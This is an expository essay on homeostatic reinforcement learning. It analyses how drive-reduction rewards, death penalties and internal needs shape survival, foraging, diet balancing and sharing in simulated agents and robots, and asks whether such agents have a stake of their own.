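The equivalence proof doesn't cover this case, because it considers only paths that end at the set point, where the last drive is zero. For a path that ends in death after w steps, call the drive at death L. The drives in between still carry a factor of 1 − γ, but L occurs only once in the sum, so it keeps its full weight:

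discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(w−2)D_{w−1}) − γ^(w−1)L

If the agent had stayed alive at drive L for ever, the bracket would have continued with γ^(w−1)L + γ^w L + …, which adds up to γ^(w−1)L/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives the last term in the formula. The drive-reduction reward therefore scores a dead agent as if it had stayed at its last deviation for ever.

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the total penalty for living on is a weighted average of the agent's future drives. Dying on the next step gives a higher return only if L is below that average. With a reward of −D, the penalty for living on is the same average divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, a death at a drive of 5 then gives a higher return than any life with an average drive above 0.5, and at γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to 0.05. The more weight such an agent gives to the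 future, the lower its average drive has to be for living to give the higher return.

Drive reduction can still favour death when there are several variables. Suppose the warehouse robot is low on charge and hot, with each deviation at 0.8 and each bound at 1. If its drive is the sum of the squared deviations, it starts at 1.28. Plugging itself in returns its charge to the set point, but the charger heats it just past its limit. The robot dies at a drive of about 1 and earns a reward of about 0.28. If it can't cool down and its state would otherwise stay the same, it earns 0 by staying alive. The simulated animal's bounds also form a square around the set point, so it can die at a drive of 1 but be alive near a corner of the square at a drive of almost 2.

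### Death penalties and survival bonuses

A designer can also deal with the problem directly by subtracting a fixed penalty when the agent dies or adding a bonus for every step it survives. The table shows both methods applied to the same choice between living on at a drive of 2 and dying at a drive of 5.

| Reward | Live on, γ = 0.9 | Die, γ = 0.9 | Live on, γ = 0.99 | Die, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
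| −D | −20 | −5 | −200 | −5 |
| −D, with a penalty of 20 for dying | −20 | −25 | −200 | −25 |
| −D, with a bonus of 2 per step survived | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Drive reduction | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The penalty of 20 is enough at γ = 0.9 but far too small at γ = 0.99, where it would have to exceed 195. The bonus works in both columns because an agent that dies loses all its later bonuses. A bonus of b per step has the same effect on the choice as a death penalty of b/(1 − γ), which grows with γ. But a bonus of 2 is enough here only because the drive is 2. An agent that could not get its drive below 4 would again earn more by dying.

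The drive-reduction reward is also equivalent, apart from a constant and a change of scale, to the reward −D with a death penalty of γL/(1 − γ), which is 45 in the example at γ = 0.9. The designer doesn't have to tune this penalty, but can't choose it either. It makes death exactly as bad as staying at the brink forever, so a designer who thinks death is worse will need to add a further penalty.

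Large penalties and bonuses make an agent give up more of everything else to reduce a small risk of death, though they don't change the ranking of policies that never die. With a big enough penalty, the warehouse robot will sit beside its dock. They also give little guidance to an agent that is still far from danger. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that lies a thousand steps ahead counts for about 0.04, and in the animal simulation a thousand steps is only 50 seconds. A starving animal with four minutes left would get almost no signal from the penalty to look for food. The drive-reduction reward arrives with the first meal. Yoshida and colleagues use the drop in squared distance from the set point, multiplied by 100, so a ball of food that raises one level from −0.5 to −0.4 earns 9.

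Their full reward also subtracts small penalties for tilting the torso and for using the motors. Because these penalties continue for as long as the animal lives, they give it a slight incentive to die. If all eight joints exert a torque of 1, the motor penalty is 0.004 per step, or 0.4 over the whole future at γ = 0.99. The difference between dying at a bound and getting back to the set point can be 100, so penalties of this size are unlikely to matter. They could matter if a designer raised them a hundredfold to save electricity.

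Another option is to keep death out of the reward. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe constrained methods, which maximise reward while holding the expected total of a separate cost below a fixed budget. They suggest that some harms can be traded against reward, but that loss of viability may be better treated as a non-negotiable bound. If the cost counts deaths, no reward from food or tasks can justify exceeding the budget. Because the budget limits an average, any budget above zero still allows some deaths. They also suggest that the cost of a serious injury may stand in for all the states from which the agent can no longer obtain reward. A death penalty can be read the same way, as a stand-in for a loss that the algorithm would have counted without it if the agent's life had been worth more than zero.

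Yoshida (2018) derived the reward from a probabilistic theory of survival, and agents trained on it learned to survive in several environments, including some with visual input. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated body with continuous motor control to compare reward definitions from earlier studies. The difference in drive from one step to the next performed best. The 2024 animal study uses that reward and cites a longer paper from the same year as showing that it achieves homeostasis and has computational advantages.

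The boundary term may explain this result, since a reward that only penalises deviation can teach an agent to die. Drive reduction may also help because it gives prompt feedback, as reward shaping does, which would speed up learning even if the agent could not die. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by training an agent on −D with a final reward of −L/(1 − γ) at death. That agent would have the same best policy as one trained on drive reduction, so any remaining gap in performance would come from the feedback.

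### Avoiding danger without having met it

The 100,000 agents that Keramati and Gutkin simulated for 1,500 steps all started 30 units from the set point and stayed within 61 units of it. They stayed close because each outward step was punished at once, which made them less likely to repeat it. The low probability of many steps in a row in the same direction can't be the main reason, because a random walk also drifts outwards while going back and forth. An agent that moved at random for 1,500 steps would typically finish about 39 units from where it started, and out of 100,000 such agents some would go several times as far.

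The result held for different starting points, exploration rates and exponents. It also held when Keramati and Gutkin set the discount factor to 0 and to 1. The equivalence proof fails at 1, so the agents' caution doesn't depend on the proof.

Keramati and Gutkin say that their agent doesn't "voluntarily" endanger itself, but this depends on a forgiving environment. The internal state changes only when the agent changes it, by one unit at a time, and a step back towards the set point is always available and always works. In effect, there is food everywhere and no metabolism. The word "voluntarily" matters because an animal that does nothing will starve. The simulated animal in the field has to learn to walk to food while its levels fall, because turning back can't save it.

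Even the gentle world would be dangerous if it had a fatal limit close to the starting point, such as 35. An agent is equally likely to go either way in a state it has never visited, so there is a 1 in 32 chance that its first five steps all go outwards. More than 3,000 of the 100,000 agents would die within five steps, before they had any reason to turn back.

### The policy outlives the body

Training with resets avoids this problem by letting the agent die as often as it needs to. The last steps before a death carry negative rewards, and the next round of updates makes the actions that led there less likely. The policy survives the death and is running nine other bodies at the time. A terminal stake, in which deviation ends the episode, therefore belongs to the simulated body. Death ends a particular combination of nutrient levels, position and posture, and the program then supplies another.

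If the agent is the individual animal and the network is only what it inherits, then the animal's death is real, but the animal has very little to lose. Early in training, each copy of the field runs for about 30,000 steps between updates, long enough for four animals in a row to starve with the same network weights. Neither the animal that dies nor the next one learns anything from that life. Once training is over, a death doesn't even provide data. Yoshida and colleagues fixed the trained networks, tested them for 8,000 steps on unfamiliar diets, and computed their statistics only from the animals that survived.

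The best reply to this argument is that evolution also shapes animals through deaths. Animals are born with much of what they need to stay alive. Mahajan and Seymour give the example of neophobia, the fear of unfamiliar things, which they interpret as a pessimistic initial estimate of those things' value. A mouse that avoids a strange object on first sight inherited that caution because less cautious animals left fewer descendants. The lineage outlives each mouse, as the network outlives each simulated animal, but nobody concludes from this that the mouse has nothing at stake.

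I think the reply succeeds against a simple version of the argument.

A learning process that outlasts an individual doesn't cancel whatever stake the individual has. But the mouse has a stake because it keeps rebuilding its own tissues and learns things during its life that are lost when it dies, and the simulated animal does neither. The network is also only loosely comparable to a lineage, because a lineage shrinks when its members die before breeding and can die out, whereas the network would still exist if the animals in all ten fields died at once.

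An agent that learned during its own lifetime would be closer to the mouse. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, hypothesizes that homeostatic rewards can produce such an agent. In meta-reinforcement learning, training over many episodes yields a network that can itself learn within an episode, typically by storing what it discovers in its ongoing activity while its weights stay fixed. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, discuss a hypothetical architecture that combines this kind of learning with homeostasis, and suggest that active exploration and an implicit model of the world might emerge from it. If a reset clears the network's activity, death destroys what the agent learned for itself, although the weights, which contain the ability to learn, survive.

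The other way to close the gap is to train the weights themselves in a single life. This is easy when nothing can kill the agent. Keramati and Gutkin's agent took its million steps without a reset, and the agent built by Laurencon and colleagues kept exploring after both its resources had fallen below zero. When death is possible and final, the agent can't learn from a penalty for dying, because no updates follow it. It has to learn from what happens inside the bounds, where a rising drive can signal danger while there is still time to act. It also needs some protection before it has learned anything. Mahajan and Seymour list several sources of protection, including cautious starting estimates, demonstrations by a teacher and watching others make mistakes.

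Yoshida and colleagues suggest a compromise as a model of how insects adapt to new foods. They would first train agents to move and forage in a general environment, with no limit on the number of deaths, then place a single agent in a new situation and let it continue learning there. The first stage would represent evolution, and the second would represent one animal's life. If the agent died in the second stage and nobody had saved its weights, everything it had learned in that stage would be lost, but the network from the first stage would still be on disk.

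## Examining what the trained agents do

The earliest of these agents operated in small environments and had only a few actions. Ashby's homeostat had searched for stable settings at random, which takes too long when there are many settings to try. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, replaced the random search with reinforcement learning on a reward derived from the probability of survival. His agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable. One reward covered all of this, so an agent had to learn to tell food from poison by how each affected its internal variables.

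### Walking that nobody rewarded

In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, a 2024 article in the journal Neural Networks, Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi trained agents to control their movements continuously, which is much harder than choosing among ready-made actions. Some of the agents received images along with other sensory input. The main result, as Yoshida and colleagues explain in their review, is that whole-body movement develops as a side effect of regulating the internal state, because a hungry agent can't relieve its hunger by internal adjustments alone and has to get to food.

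In the simulation where an animal forages for red and blue food, the policy sets the torque at each of the animal's eight joints. It receives 27 numbers about the animal's posture and movement, 40 about the food around it and two for its nutrient levels. The food sensors divide the surroundings into 20 sectors of 18 degrees and measure how close the nearest ball of each colour is in each sector, up to five metres away. The animal eats a ball automatically when its torso comes close enough. The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, a standard choice for training robots in simulation.

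Engineers who want a simulated robot to walk usually reward it for moving forward. In this experiment, a step earns nothing unless it leads to food. An untrained animal gets its first positive rewards when its flailing happens to carry it to a food ball, and Yoshida and colleagues made this more likely by putting 20 balls in the field. A small penalty for tilting the torso directly encouraged the animal to stay upright, but it had no separate reward for walking or finding its way to food.

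*Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) adds an attention mechanism to the policy network to help it learn behaviour suited to the state of the body. Such behaviour can't depend only on what the agent sees, since a hungry animal and a full one may need to act differently in the same field.

### How the simulated animal balances its diet

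Once their animal could forage, Yoshida and colleagues compared its diet with those of real animals, using the nutritional geometry framework, a method from nutritional biology. A biologist first lets an animal choose freely between two foods and records how much of each nutrient it eats over a fixed period, which is called its intake target. The biologist then offers a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients, so that the animal can't reach the target for one nutrient without missing it for the other.

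Suppose the target is 10 units of red nutrient and 10 of blue, and the only food available is 80 per cent red. The framework describes three ways to compromise:

| Rule | What the animal does | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | Gets as near to the target as the food allows | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Equal distance | Eats until the excess of red equals the shortage of blue | 16 | 4 |
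| No interaction | Eats until blue is right and ignores red | 40 | 10 |

Biologists have observed all three patterns in locusts. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced them by training agents with the same reward and learning settings but different metabolisms. In the basic metabolism, the two nutrients run down independently. In the second, a surplus of one nutrient makes up for a shortage of the other. In the third, the body immediately discards any excess of one nutrient and never runs short of it.

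They then fixed the trained weights and tested each animal on foods with about seven different balances, from mostly blue to mostly red, with 20 sessions for each. The total amounts eaten followed the three expected curves fairly closely. The animals' choices during the first 100 meals also fitted their metabolisms. Those with independent nutrients picked the colour they lacked, while those that could substitute one nutrient for the other ate only when they were short of both.

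This is good evidence that the policies regulate the variables they were trained on. It is weaker evidence about locusts, because the designers had built most of each compromise into the simulated metabolism. If a surplus of red can replace missing blue, only the total matters, and an animal that keeps the total right will follow the equal-distance rule. Biologists had already proposed substitution to explain that rule. The simulation also shows that a policy controlling individual joints can produce the pattern over thousands of steps.

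The animals with independent nutrients departed from their curve when the food was mostly red. In training, blue balls had always supplied blue nutrient. In the tests, every ball had the same contents whatever its colour, so blue balls also contained mostly red nutrient. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls as they had in training, even though they already had too much red. Their nutrient levels reflected the growing excess, but their network weights were fixed, so they could not learn that colour no longer indicated what a ball contained.

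In another experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the basic metabolism but changed the reward, giving blue up to 16 times as much weight as red in the drive. As this weight increased, the agents tolerated larger errors in red, and their diets moved from the closest-distance rule towards the no-interaction rule.

At a weighting of 16 to 1, a red deviation of 1, which kills the animal, adds no more to the drive than a blue deviation of a quarter, which is harmless. An animal that followed this weighting exactly would die on the food that is 80 per cent red. Metabolism uses 1.2 units of blue over an 8,000-step test. Replacing them would take 60 balls of this food, which would also supply 4.8 units of red. The animal would end up 3.6 units above its red set point, and it can survive an excess of only 1.

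Many animals died in these tests, although the tests lasted only about a fifth longer than an animal can survive without eating. For some combinations of food and weighting, fewer than 10 of the 20 animals survived, and Yoshida and colleagues left those combinations out of their averages. Unfamiliar food must have caused some of the deaths. But the arithmetic shows that a drive and the viable bounds can conflict, and training adjusts the policy to the drive.

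### Adapting within a lifetime

An agent would need some memory of what it had tried to learn that the colours had changed. Yoshida tested an agent with such memory in 2025 on a much simpler problem, a feeding machine with three arms. One arm holds food, and pulling it delivers a meal nine times out of ten. The food has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. The agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0 and viable bounds at −1 and 1. It uses 0.05 units per step and gains 0.12 from a meal, and it can rest instead of pulling an arm.

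An agent that always pulled the right arm would gain 0.058 units per step on average, so it would have to rest now and then to avoid dying of excess. One that pulled arms at random would lose 0.014 per step and typically starve after about 70 steps. The longest possible life is 2,000 steps, during which the food moves about 20 times. The agent also has to judge when to give up on an arm, since a single empty pull is weak evidence that the food has moved.

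Yoshida used a recurrent network, which carries some of its activity over from one step to the next. The network's inputs were the agent's energy level and previous action. In tests with the weights fixed, this agent survived longer than a comparison agent that didn't receive its previous action. In an example run, it switched arms when the food moved, whereas the comparison agent survived only when the food stayed at one particular arm. The comparison agent could sense that its energy had risen but had no direct record of which arm the food had come from.

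The agent explored without being rewarded for it, but the experiment doesn't show that homeostasis is responsible, because every agent in it learned from the same drive-reduction reward. Agents succeeded or failed depending on whether they received information about their own actions. Jane Wang and colleagues had already obtained this kind of learning with ordinary rewards in 2016. Yoshida trained an agent of their type, which receives its latest reward as an extra input. It quickly reached the maximum lifespan and learned faster than the agent that had to infer the reward from its energy level. Giving that second agent four successive energy readings instead of one improved its results, as one would expect, since a fall in drive is a difference between two readings.

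### Shelters, stockpiles and cautious lizards

In more complicated worlds, an agent can look after itself in more indirect ways. *Crafter* is a two-dimensional survival game, similar to Minecraft, in which the player needs food, water and sleep and has to deal with monsters. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that an agent trained on homeostasis in Crafter learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. Yoshida (2024), in *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis*, a report to his funder, singles out the shelters because building them is less obviously connected to homeostasis than eating is. A wall doesn't feed the agent, but it helps later by keeping monsters out.

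The shelter is an impressive example of planning ahead, but the game's programmers had supplied blocks that can be stacked and monsters that the blocks keep out. Building a shelter also doesn't require a set point for each need. Robohub's *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes agents trained to minimise surprise, and illustrates the idea with an agent that can build a house to reduce the effect of unpredictable weather.

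Planning ahead doesn't require learning by trial and error either. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) studies foragers that minimise a combination of homeostatic error and the cost of moving. The paper derives the best behaviour mathematically for one-dimensional worlds and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find policies for two-dimensional ones. When resources were sparse, the foragers planned ahead, for instance by stocking up. Different optimisation methods evidently produce such planning if the objective covers a long enough period and the world rewards preparation.

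A more direct test of the internal variables uses an artificial agent modelled on desert lizards, which regulate their temperature by moving between warm and cool places. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes a version that balances temperature against energy, hydration, security and mating. Its controller is a neural mass model, which represents the combined activity of large groups of neurons. The agent outperformed a control agent that could not sense its own internal state (interoception) in efficiency, fairness and stability. The designers also built a "cautious" agent that put security above its other needs.

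### Robots with invented needs and real ones

Robots with needs are older than homeostatic reinforcement learning. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* traces them to the late 1990s, when Velásquez built Cathexis, an architecture in which several behaviours competed for control of a robot. Ronald Arkin and colleagues later programmed AIBO, Sony's robot dog, to choose behaviours that regulated its needs. Social robots that learn from their needs come from the same tradition, and according to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, their common goal is to keep a measure of well-being as high as possible. Their needs affect behaviour only after passing a threshold. The motivation to act then grows with the need and with the presence of something that could satisfy it.

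The Cyber Rodent project, which Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe described in 2005, took self-preservation more literally. Its small wheeled robots could recharge from battery packs on the floor and copy their programs to one another by infrared. A robot that found no battery packs would eventually stop, however its reward function valued energy. Doya supervised Yoshida's master's degree a few years before Yoshida began publishing on homeostatic agents.

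Mini is a tabletop companion robot for older people, built at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, Maroto-Gómez, Burguete-Alventosa and colleagues (2024) gave it four software variables that run from 0 to 100 and produce hunger, thirst, fatigue and boredom. A person feeds Mini by holding a tag representing broccoli up to a reader in its belly. A speaker then plays chewing sounds and the hunger variable falls by 10. Drinking works the same way. Mini sleeps when the lights are off and plays when its camera detects a user.

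The robot Mini's well-being is 100 minus the average of its four deficits. Mini chooses actions using a model of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and reward. It trained in simulation for 1,000 rounds, in which tags, users and darkness appeared at random. Mini learned which action met each need, and it favoured eating when it was both hungry and bored. The designers had made hunger grow faster than boredom, and had set a meal to reduce hunger by 10 units and a game to reduce boredom by 6.

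In the test on the real robot, every deficit started at 50. Mini announced what it needed, and a user in the laboratory supplied it. Over five minutes, well-being rose from 50 to around 90. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues explain that well-being couldn't reach 100 because Mini's other needs grow while it attends to one. Another reason is that Mini ignores any deficit of 20 or less.

The result shows that a policy trained in simulation works on the robot, but it doesn't show how much the learning contributed. Mini can eat only when it is hungry and someone has presented the broccoli, so the program rules out most mistakes. A rule that always asked for help with the largest deficit might have done just as well with such a cooperative user, but the study didn't test one. It also didn't evaluate how users responded to the behaviour, which Maroto-Gómez and colleagues list as future work.

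In another simulation, a user either caressed or hit the robot. The model learned to expect good things from the friendly user and to avoid the unfriendly one. The hits didn't raise any of the four deficits, even though avoiding them looks like self-protection. The designers had scored the hits directly as negative rewards, as they might have scored a lost game.

Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi brought homeostatic reinforcement learning closer to a robot's actual body in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024). Yoshida tells his funder that the robot used physical information from inside itself as interoception, and that this was the first time anyone had made behaviour emerge from homeostasis on a real robot. He doesn't list the variables or say which were measured and which were simulated. Whether this was the first time depends on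 what counts as emergence. Robots with needs had existed for more than twenty years, but many of them, like Mini, chose from actions a programmer had written in advance.

Reading a physical sensor doesn't in itself raise the stake. If a robot earns less reward when a motor reaches 45°C instead of 40°C, but the motor runs equally well at both temperatures, the stake still exists only in the score. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) worked with temperatures that do have consequences. Walking heats a robot's motors, and a motor that gets too hot can trigger a protection system that cuts the robot's work short. Their policy receives the motor temperatures, and the reward discourages it from exceeding a limit. They tested it on a four-legged robot made by Unitree.

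AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release for a proposal called interoceptive AI, says that robots already monitor their batteries, temperatures and wear. It describes the next step as letting those conditions influence learning and decisions instead of only triggering fixed responses. Qian and colleagues do this with heat, but their stated purpose is to let the robot carry out longer tasks. They present motor temperature as an engineering constraint and do not claim that the robot has concerns of its own.

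### In what sense the behaviour is autonomous

The studies differ in what happens to the agent when regulation fails, and the differences don't follow how lifelike the agents look.

| Agent | What the designers supplied | Grade of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated forager | Two nutrients and their metabolism, food, a penalty for tilting, a new body after each death | Terminal |
| Agent with the three-armed feeder | Energy and its rate of loss, a memory, a record of its last action, resets | Terminal |
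| Agent in Crafter | Internal needs, and a game with monsters and building blocks | Terminal |
| Mini | Four deficits, four ready-made actions, a person to bring supplies | Scored |
| Cyber Rodent | Battery packs and rewards for catching them | Functional once the battery runs out |
| Heat-aware walking robot | Motor temperature limits and a walking task | Functional once the protection system cuts in |

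Mini announces its hunger, but its motors and speaker would work just as well at maximum hunger. The walking robot doesn't express anything about its condition, though it can lose the use of its legs if its motors overheat. Even then, overheating threatens only the robot's ability to act, and its trained policy would be intact once the motors cooled.

Yoshida says he is interested in autonomous behaviour in robots "with motivation grounded in their own bodies". In their review, Yoshida and colleagues claim that the method learns to meet several needs without any reward system defined outside the agent's body. Candia-Rivera goes further and argues that homeostatic variables influence reward, policy and exploration in ways that can't be reduced to externally defined objectives.

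A robot that computes its reward from its own sensors can keep learning where nobody is available to score it. It also needs fewer instructions, because one reward covers walking, choosing food and stopping when full. The simulated forager is autonomous in the sense that no operator selects its next action and no engineer rewards each skill separately.

Where a program computes the reward doesn't determine who chose it. A programmer could move the code that calculates the forager's drive from the part of the program that describes its body to the part that describes the field, and the forager would still receive the same numbers and learn the same policy. Horibe and Yoshida classify homeostasis as extrinsic motivation, and keep "intrinsic" for motives such as curiosity, which they think come after the need to go on existing. This classification doesn't settle whose objective homeostasis is,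 because it only distinguishes bodily needs from curiosity.

The variety of unrewarded skills doesn't settle whether the agents have something at stake either. A chess program rewarded only for winning learns to defend its king and sacrifice pieces, but nobody concludes that it has its own reasons for wanting to win. Any objective that takes many steps to achieve will tend to produce intermediate skills if the optimiser is good enough and the environment allows them.

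An agent can learn to regulate itself for the sake of something else, even though regulation looks more distinctive. The simulated forager could be trained on a reward of 1 for every ball it eats, with no reward for its nutrient levels. Near the upper bound for either nutrient, it has to wait up to 667 steps before metabolism makes room for another ball of that colour. At a discount factor of 0.99, a ball that far away is worth only about 0.001, so the forager would get more reward by eating another ball at once, even though this would kill it. At 0.9999, the same ball is worth about 0.94 and dying would forfeit a long series of later meals, so the best policy is to stay alive and eat only as fast as metabolism allows.

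An observer would then see an animal that walks to food, stops when it is full and avoids dying, although the designer had rewarded it for eating as much as possible. There are good reasons to use the drive-reduction reward instead, since it would keep the animal's nutrients closer to the set point and be less sensitive to the discount factor. But an observer could not infer from the foraging alone that the animal's survival was the objective.

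In the weighting experiment, the objective came directly from the designers. Yoshida and colleagues changed how much each nutrient counted, and the animals' diets changed to match. They conclude that engineers can use drives and metabolism to predict and design an agent's long-term behavior, and they suggest household robots as one application. This degree of control makes it hard to regard the balance among a robot's needs as its own, since the robot would defend a different balance just as readily if it had been trained with different weights.

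## Making deviation impair the agent's own working

The simulated forager can walk as well on its last step before starving as on its first. With a functional stake, the internal variable affects the mechanisms that regulate it, so a failure to regulate it makes further failures more likely.

Suppose the warehouse robot's electronics use 0.05 percentage points of charge per second and its motors use another 0.05 per metre. At one metre per second, a 100-metre trip to the dock uses 10 points. If low charge slows the robot to a quarter of that speed, the trip takes 400 seconds and uses 25 points. A robot that sets out at 30 per cent would arrive with 20 per cent at full speed, but at the slower speed it reaches its lower bound of 10 per cent with 20 metres still to go. A slowed robot 100 metres from the dock therefore can't get there without crossing that bound if its charge is below 35 per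 cent, even though it still works. Adaptivity requires its policy to respond to approaching danger while there is still time.

### A classifier that regulates its own learning rate

Man and colleagues built a functional stake into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The vulnerable quantity is the learning rate, which determines how far each error moves the network's weights. The network hardly learns from new examples if the rate is too low, and if it is too high, each example overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones.

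The program repeats the following cycle:

1. The network receives an image and predicts which digit it shows.
2. The predicted digit brings with it a possible change to the learning rate. The designers decided in advance which digits would raise the rate and which would lower it.
3. The program makes a simulated copy of the network with the changed rate. A learning rate can't affect a network's answers until the network has learned something at that rate, so the copy has to train before the comparison means anything.
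4. The program compares the copy with the original on recent examples whose correct labels it has.
5. If the copy does better, the network accepts the change. Otherwise it keeps its old rate.
6. The network goes on learning at the resulting rate, and the next image arrives.

To make the task harder, the experimenters swapped labels during training. After a swap of 3 and 8, for example, the correct answer for a picture of a 3 was "8" until another swap changed it. This is a form of concept shift, a change over time in the relationship between data and labels. The number of swaps ranged from none to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training images).

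Man and colleagues compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random, using 20 replicates. The random control matters because a varying rate might help in a changing world even if nothing regulates it. When the labels never changed, the homeostatic network was slightly less accurate. Its advantage was greatest at 500 swaps per epoch, where the constant-rate network's accuracy fell to near chance (10 per cent for ten digits). In the version they presented in 2024, Man and colleagues report that the homeostatic network also performed well when the rate of swapping changed over time.

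If an epoch uses all 60,000 images in the standard training set, 500 swaps per epoch means one every 120 images. If each swap involves two digits chosen at random, a given digit keeps its label for about 600 images on average, and only about 60 of those show that digit. A network with a low learning rate is still averaging over several outdated labels when the next one arrives, so keeping up requires a high learning rate. The same high rate would make the network less accurate if the labels stayed fixed.

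### Whether the classifier has skin in the game

Man and colleagues say their design gives the network "skin in the game", because what it perceives affects its own ability to learn. They argue that this makes accurate recognition desirable to the network itself. The effect on learning is real. A programmer could rename the "glucose" variable "unread messages", but a learning rate, whatever it is called, determines how fast the network learns.

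The network's standard of success is less clearly its own. The deciding criterion in step 5 is accuracy on labels that come from outside. When the experimenters swap the labels for 3 and 8, a network that still calls a 3 a "3" starts to fail the test, and it passes again once it learns to call it an "8". The designers also set the digits' effects on the learning rate, since the shape of a 7 isn't good for a neural network in the way that sugar is good for a bacterium.

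Man and colleagues reply that their learner doesn't maximise an arbitrary reward. This is fair for the learning rate, in which the network has a functional stake because it needs a suitable rate to do anything that depends on learning. But which rate is suitable depends on the task, and the experimenters chose the task, so they defined what counts as doing well.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the perceived digits contribute. A misread digit still leads to a proposed change in the rate, and that change is tested against the copy like any other, so the benefit might come entirely from the test. An experimenter could check this by proposing changes with a coin toss and keeping the test. Neither control does this, because neither the constant rate nor the wandering one is tested against the copy.

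Engineers already have other ways to adjust learning during training. Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes each weight's step size according to the recent history of its errors. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their network with it. Their results therefore show that a network that regulates its learning rate can beat one that doesn't, but not that vulnerability is a better way to regulate it than ordinary optimisation.

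The network is also well protected from harm. It tries each change on a copy of itself first, which an animal can't do with food that might be poisonous. If the network's learning rate fell to zero, its weights would stop changing, but it would still classify digits with whatever skill it had.

### Agents that depend on each other for food

Kingson Man later worked with Naoto Yoshida on reinforcement-learning agents that can become too hungry to move. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man asked when such agents would help each other. Their simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and chooses at each step between eating and passing food to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming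 low at each step. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent that had food. In two, it could observe its partner's energy. In two, half of its partner's drive was added to its own, so it was worse off whenever its partner was hungry.

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's need raises its own drive | Result |
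|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shares mostly when the partner is hungry |

Seeing the partner's need had no effect unless the need also entered the agent's drive. Yoshida and Man explain that an agent that passes food always risks leaving its own energy low, so an agent whose drive depends only on its own energy should always eat.

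The agent doesn't feed its partner, even though the partner's starvation ends the episode for both of them, because the drive-reduction reward scores an agent as if it had stayed at its last level of drive for ever. An agent that is well fed when its partner starves therefore loses nothing. It even scores slightly better than if it had lived on, because its energy would sometimes have fallen in a longer life. Once the agent's drive includes its partner's hunger, letting the partner starve lowers the agent's score, because the agent is scored as if that hunger never ended.

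*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* reports the same result in two larger environments. In one, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents move around a field and can collect, eat or pass food. An agent in the field can't move once its energy falls below −0.7, and it dies at −1. It uses 0.001 units per step, so its partner has about 300 steps to save it after it stops moving. Random accidents also drop an agent's energy to −0.7, about once every 1,000 steps for the pair.

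Only the field gives the agents a functional stake. In the other two tasks, a starving agent can do everything that a well-fed one can. A functional stake can be severe, since no policy lets an immobile agent in the field rescue itself. In one recorded run with affective empathy, an agent fetched a piece of food for its immobile partner, which got the partner moving again. The same trained network controlled both agents, so in the uncoupled conditions the network that failed to help also controlled the agent that needed help.

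In the 2025 experiments, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from a five-number signal, a crude equivalent of a facial expression. A fixed network produced each agent's signal from its energy. The agent learned to decode its own signals, which it could check against its own energy, and applied the same decoder to its partner's.

In the row of five squares, pairs with full empathy and a trained decoder survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. Pairs with cognitive empathy lasted about 300 to 370, close to the 333 steps an agent starting at its set point would take to starve without food. Pairs with full empathy and an untrained decoder still lasted more than 1,100 steps, which the researchers hadn't expected. An untrained decoder's output can still change with the partner's energy, so an agent acting to reduce its partner's estimated need may sometimes feed the partner by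 luck.

### A mortal agent that bargains for protection

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave an agent a body that starts with 350 units of health and never regains any it loses. Damage also makes the body more fragile, so the same event does twice as much harm near death as at full health. If the agent did nothing and nobody protected it, it would last about 61 encounters with other people, compared with about 87 if its fragility didn't increase.

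The people are simulated partners who ask the agent questions, some politely and some as if conducting a business transaction. The agent can answer or refuse, and it can ask for protection by appealing to the partner's sympathy or proposing an exchange. Each encounter normally does 4 units of damage before adjusting for fragility, but a partner who agrees to protect the agent prevents all of it. Answering and asking for protection uses 1.75 units, refusing while asking for protection uses 0.25, and refusing silently uses none.

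At full health, then, answering is better than silence only if the chance of protection exceeds about 44 per cent. Refusing while asking for protection is better than silence if that chance exceeds about 6 per cent. The agent selects one of the four actions, and a fixed program supplies the words. It has to learn the actual chances from experience, through how partners respond to each kind of reply after each style of request.

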